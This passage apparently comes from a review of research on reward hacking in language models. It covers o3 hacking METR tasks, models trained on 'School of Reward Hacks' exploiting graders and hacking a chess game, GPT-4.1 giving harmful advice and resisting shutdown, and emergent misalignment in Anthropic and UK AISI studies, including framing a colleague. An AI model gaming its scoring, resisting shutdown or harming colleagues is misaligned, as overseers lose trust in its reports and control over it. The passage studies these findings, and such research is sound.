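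A model may also hack a task because it learned to hack while training on other tasks. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. If o3 learned in training that hacking was rewarded, it carried that behaviour over to METR's tasks. Generalisation from training would then be a cause of hacking separate from any fault in the reward for the task at hand.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), tested how far hacking spreads by training models on 1,073 short example conversations. In each, a user set a harmless task and explained how they would score the answer, and the assistant gave a poor answer that scored well, such as a piece of writing filled with the phrases the user planned to count. The trained models also exploited new kinds of scoring, and they tended to pick less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. One tried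 to hack a computer chess game in 94% of runs, though nothing in its training involved playing chess.

The effect sometimes went beyond hacking. GPT-4.1 began to give harmful advice and resist shutdown in tests, even though the researchers had removed harmful and dishonest answers from the examples. This broader effect did not appear when they trained the model only on the coding examples, but it did when ordinary conversations greatly outnumbered the hacking examples. Removing most of the hacks from a training set therefore might not prevent it. However, the models learned by imitating examples, not from rewards, and the tasks were simpler than those that models hack in practice.

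In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models in programming environments that the company uses for its own models. They first told the models about possible hacks, in the prompt or through invented documents. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests. More varied safety training with human feedback was one of the measures that reduced this wider misbehaviour, which gives some support to METR's suggestion about coverage.

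Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce these results with open models. They reproduced the hacking easily, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. After training on invented documents and then on hackable problems, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 12.8% and 10.0% of the broader tests. In a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, the rates were 65% and 39%. But the same model also became slightly more likely to misbehave when the training problems had no faults to exploit. In another version of the experiment, the largest model misbehaved less after learning to hack.

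The invented documents may explain part of the disagreement. For two of the four open models, training on them increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such increase in their models. Some of the wider misbehaviour in the open models could therefore come from what they learned about hacking from the documents rather than from being rewarded for it. The studies also used different models and training methods, so it is still unclear how often rewarded hacking leads to other kinds of harm. There is stronger evidence that rewarded hacking leads to more hacking on new tasks.

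We know less about whether verifiable rewards can also make a model sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during the training stage that used verifiable rewards, but their measurements do not show that reward hacking caused the increase.

It is also unclear whether a model must be rewarded for hacking before it hacks new tasks. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that reinforcement learning may teach models to be persistent and to try unlikely solutions, which could make hacking more common even if every reward in training were perfect. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on tasks with secure scoring and another on the same tasks with faulty scoring, then giving both copies new tasks that can be hacked. If only the second copy hacked them,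 developers could prevent the hacking by securing the scoring used in training, but if both did, developers would need to do more than that.
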